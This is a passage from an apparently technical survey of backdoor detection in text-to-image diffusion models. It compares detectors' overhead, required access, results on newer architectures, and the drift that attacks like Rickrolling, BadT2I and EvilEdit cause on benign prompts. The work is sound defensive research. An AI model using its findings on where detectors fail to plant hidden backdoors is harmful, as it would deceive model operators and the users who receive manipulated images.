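| UFID, default setting | 5 images | 4 images | About 16 s (RTX 4090), 41 s (RTX 3090) |
| BlackMirror | 6 images, plus questions about them | 5 images, plus the questions | 25.5 s (two RTX 3090s) |

The UFID times are estimates. The DAA team generated 15 images per prompt, which took 47.22 seconds, or a little over three seconds each. Zhai and colleagues counted four images, which took 33.0 seconds. UFID generates five by default. Scaling the DAA team's time to five images, UFID takes about 38 times as long as DAA-S to check a prompt, instead of 115 times.

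DAA is much faster than FTT only on prompts that the detector blocks. If a prompt passes, the model still has to finish the image, and neither method adds a noticeable delay. Wang and colleagues also found little delay on an older card, where FTT added 0.009 seconds and CDA added 0.036 seconds to a 14-second generation. Stopping early saves little on a service where nearly all prompts are benign and the detector raises few false alarms.

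NaviT2I adds computation to every benign prompt because it reruns the first step for each masked word. Zhai and colleagues put this computation at 7% to 14% of a normal generation, which corresponds to seven steps out of 100 or 50. In their own timing, however, NaviT2I took 16.7% as long as FTT, which generates one full image. The step count excludes the text encoder pass that each extra version of the prompt needs.

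NaviT2I needs more computation for longer prompts. MS-COCO captions have about six words to mask, which takes about seven steps, but a list of styles with 40 tokens to mask would need 41 steps, most of the computation for a 50-step image. The percentage overhead also depends on the image model. Some newer models need only a few steps per image, and NaviT2I's seven steps would take longer than generating an image with a four-step model. An operator with spare hardware could run the masked versions in parallel, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

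TNC-Detect only compares noise predictions that the model makes anyway. Wang and colleagues report an average of 8.3 steps per prompt, which is probably the average for triggered prompts. It can't be the average for benign prompts, because a prompt passes only after about 30 steps without an alarm. A balanced test in which most benign prompts pass would average about 15 steps even if the program flagged every triggered prompt immediately.

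SET makes 30 passes through the U-Net. Five are part of normal generation, and the other 25 add about half the work of generating a 50-step image. GrainPS needs no denoising steps.

If the operator checks flagged prompts before blocking them, a fast detector with many false alarms can require more computation overall than a slower one with few. T2IShield's search for the trigger needs at least two more images to clear a false alarm. On the VillanDiffusion models, where FTT flagged 49% of benign prompts, this would add nearly one image per benign prompt on average, almost doubling the generation work. At the 8% rate on Rickrolling, it would add only 0.16 images.

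### What a defender has to have in advance

The detectors also differ in the access, examples and settings they require. The table includes the two rewriting defences for comparison.

| Method | Model weights | Labelled triggered prompts | Benign prompts | Knowledge of the attack | What the model must have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | Yes | Yes, for the threshold | Yes | No | Cross-attention maps |
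| CDA | Yes | Yes, 3,000 | 3,000 | No | Cross-attention maps |
| DAA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Cross-attention maps, end-of-prompt token |
| NaviT2I | Yes | No | Yes | No | Readable layer outputs |
| GrainPS | Yes | No | 1,000 | No | Keys and values that depend only on the text |
| SET | Yes | No | 1,000 | No | Attention layers that the defender can scale |
| TNC-Detect | No, but records of predicted noise | No | 500 | No | Step-by-step noise prediction |
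| UFID | No | No | 20 | No | Varied images |
| BlackMirror | No | No | No | List of possible kinds of change | Images that mostly follow the prompt |
| Word and character edits | No | No | No | Yes, in the published settings | Nothing specific |
| PEPPER | No | No | No | No | Nothing specific |

A "no" under "labelled triggered prompts" means that a defender can use the published settings without such prompts, even if the developers used known backdoors to choose those settings. A defender adapting one of these methods to a different model has to choose the settings again, usually without a known backdoor to test them on.

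If a defender has no known backdoor to tune a detector on, the simplest solution is to plant one in a separate copy of the downloaded model, using a quick attack such as EvilEdit. Tuning the detector on that copy would check its settings against one kind of attack. It could also mislead the defender if the hidden backdoor is very different, since DAA-S transferred poorly when it was tuned on EvilEdit alone.

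Although BlackMirror needs no training, Li and colleagues assume that the defender knows which kinds of backdoor are possible, but not which one is present. A backdoor that changes something other than an object, patch or style may need another check.

### Models without separate cross-attention

Most of this research uses Stable Diffusion v1.4 or v1.5. Among the detectors in the table above, NaviT2I, UFID and TNC-Detect have results on a different architecture.

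The diffusion transformers in Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 process text tokens and image positions in the same attention layers, so they have no separate table of attention from image positions to words. A program could extract those weights from the larger attention table, but each position's weights on the words would no longer add up to 1, because the position also attends to the rest of the image. FTT, CDA and DAA would at least need new thresholds. After the first layer, the text's keys and values also depend on the image, so GrainPS can't compute them from the prompt alone.

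| Model and attack | Detector | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, Rickrolling (whole prompt) | NaviT2I | 0.999 | 88.7% |
| | UFID | 0.483 | 50.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, Rickrolling (style) | NaviT2I | 0.828 | 74.3% |
| | UFID | 0.545 | 51.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, BadT2I (invisible character) | TNC-Detect | 0.830 | 76.7% |
| | NaviT2I | 0.505 | 51.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, BadT2I (sentence) | TNC-Detect | 0.921 | 85.4% |
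| | NaviT2I | 0.505 | 51.4% |

Zhai and colleagues ran the tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and left out T2IShield because they couldn't apply it to that model. UFID failed even on the version of Rickrolling that replaces the whole prompt, which they attribute to the model's sensitivity to changes in the input. If the added phrases change the triggered images as much as the benign ones, UFID can't tell the two apart.

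Wang and colleagues ran the other tests and found NaviT2I no better than guessing. The two results for NaviT2I are compatible, because Rickrolling changes the text encoder, while BadT2I changes the denoising network. But in the same team's test on Stable Diffusion v1.4, NaviT2I had an AUC of 0.954 on the invisible-character version of BadT2I. The new architecture may hide the signal, or the team may have lost it when adapting NaviT2I. A test on this backdoor by NaviT2I's developers would help settle which.

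A larger U-Net also makes swapped objects harder to detect. On EvilEdit, TNC-Detect's AUC fell from 0.804 on v1.4 to 0.653 on SDXL, and NaviT2I's fell from 0.748 to 0.556. Both still had an AUC above 0.95 on SDXL for BadT2I's invisible character. Operators of newer models therefore can't assume that published results for v1.4 carry over, even if the detector runs without errors.

### Damage to prompts without a trigger

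All of these methods leave the altered weights in place, so a backdoored model may still behave abnormally on benign prompts. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, used the style-changing version of Rickrolling and tied its trigger to black-and-white photographs. When they then asked the model for a black-and-white photo of a cat, without the trigger, it produced a colour picture.

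To measure such changes, they compared the text encoder's output before and after the attack. For a prompt $x$, the semantic drift score is

$$\mathrm{SDS}(x)=1-\cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\,f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big)$$

where $f_{\text{clean}}$ and $f_{\text{bd}}$ are the embeddings from the clean and backdoored encoders. A score of 0 means that the embedding still points in the same direction.

The test of the style backdoors used 120 prompts related to the attacker's target, which combined 20 subjects with six style descriptions, and another 120 that used neutral words such as "photo" instead. None of these prompts contained a trigger. The average drift was 9.43 times as high for the related prompts as for the neutral ones when the target style was black-and-white, and 3.17 times as high when it was blurry. For a backdoor whose target was a dog, the ratio was 1.50.

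Chen and Zhu trace the damage to two competing goals in the attack's training. One goal pulls triggered prompts towards the target, and the other tries to keep ordinary prompts where they were. In their account, the target itself moves little, but the space around it has to stretch to make room for the triggered prompts. They write the shift in a prompt's embedding as $\Delta f(x)=f_{\text{bd}}(x)-f_{\text{clean}}(x)$. For a prompt at a small distance $\delta$ from the target $x_0$, it is approximately

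$$\Delta f(x_0+\delta)\approx \Delta f(x_0)+J_\Delta(x_0)\,\delta$$

The matrix $J_\Delta$ describes how quickly the shift changes from one prompt to the next. If its entries are large, two prompts with similar meanings can move by very different amounts. Consistent with this, around the target style, small differences between prompts went with larger differences in drift than around neutral prompts, and the drift was concentrated in a few directions. Some related prompts also drifted much more than average.

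Ordinary quality checks can miss this because they average over many subjects. Few captions in a general collection ask for a black-and-white picture, so even a complete failure on those captions barely changes the overall score. But the ratios don't show how many images come out wrong, because the neutral prompts' drift was close to zero. The evidence here is also limited to attacks on the encoder. Chen and Zhu found the same pattern in Rickrolling and in Nightshade, an attack that poisons training images. They also studied an image classifier built on a poisoned encoder.

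A prompt detector can't repair this damage. If it passes the request for a black-and-white cat, the user gets the wrong picture. Blocking the request would count as a false alarm in a test, because the prompt has no trigger. Rewriting the prompt may not help either, since "monochrome" or "grayscale" probably lies in the same distorted region.

Calculating the drift score requires a clean copy of the text encoder, and a defender who has one can replace the suspect encoder with it. Related models can share an encoder, as the DAA tests with Rickrolling showed, so restoring the original should remove both the backdoor and the drift if the attack changed only the encoder. It would also undo any legitimate training of the encoder, and it wouldn't remove a backdoor in the U-Net or in a LoRA.
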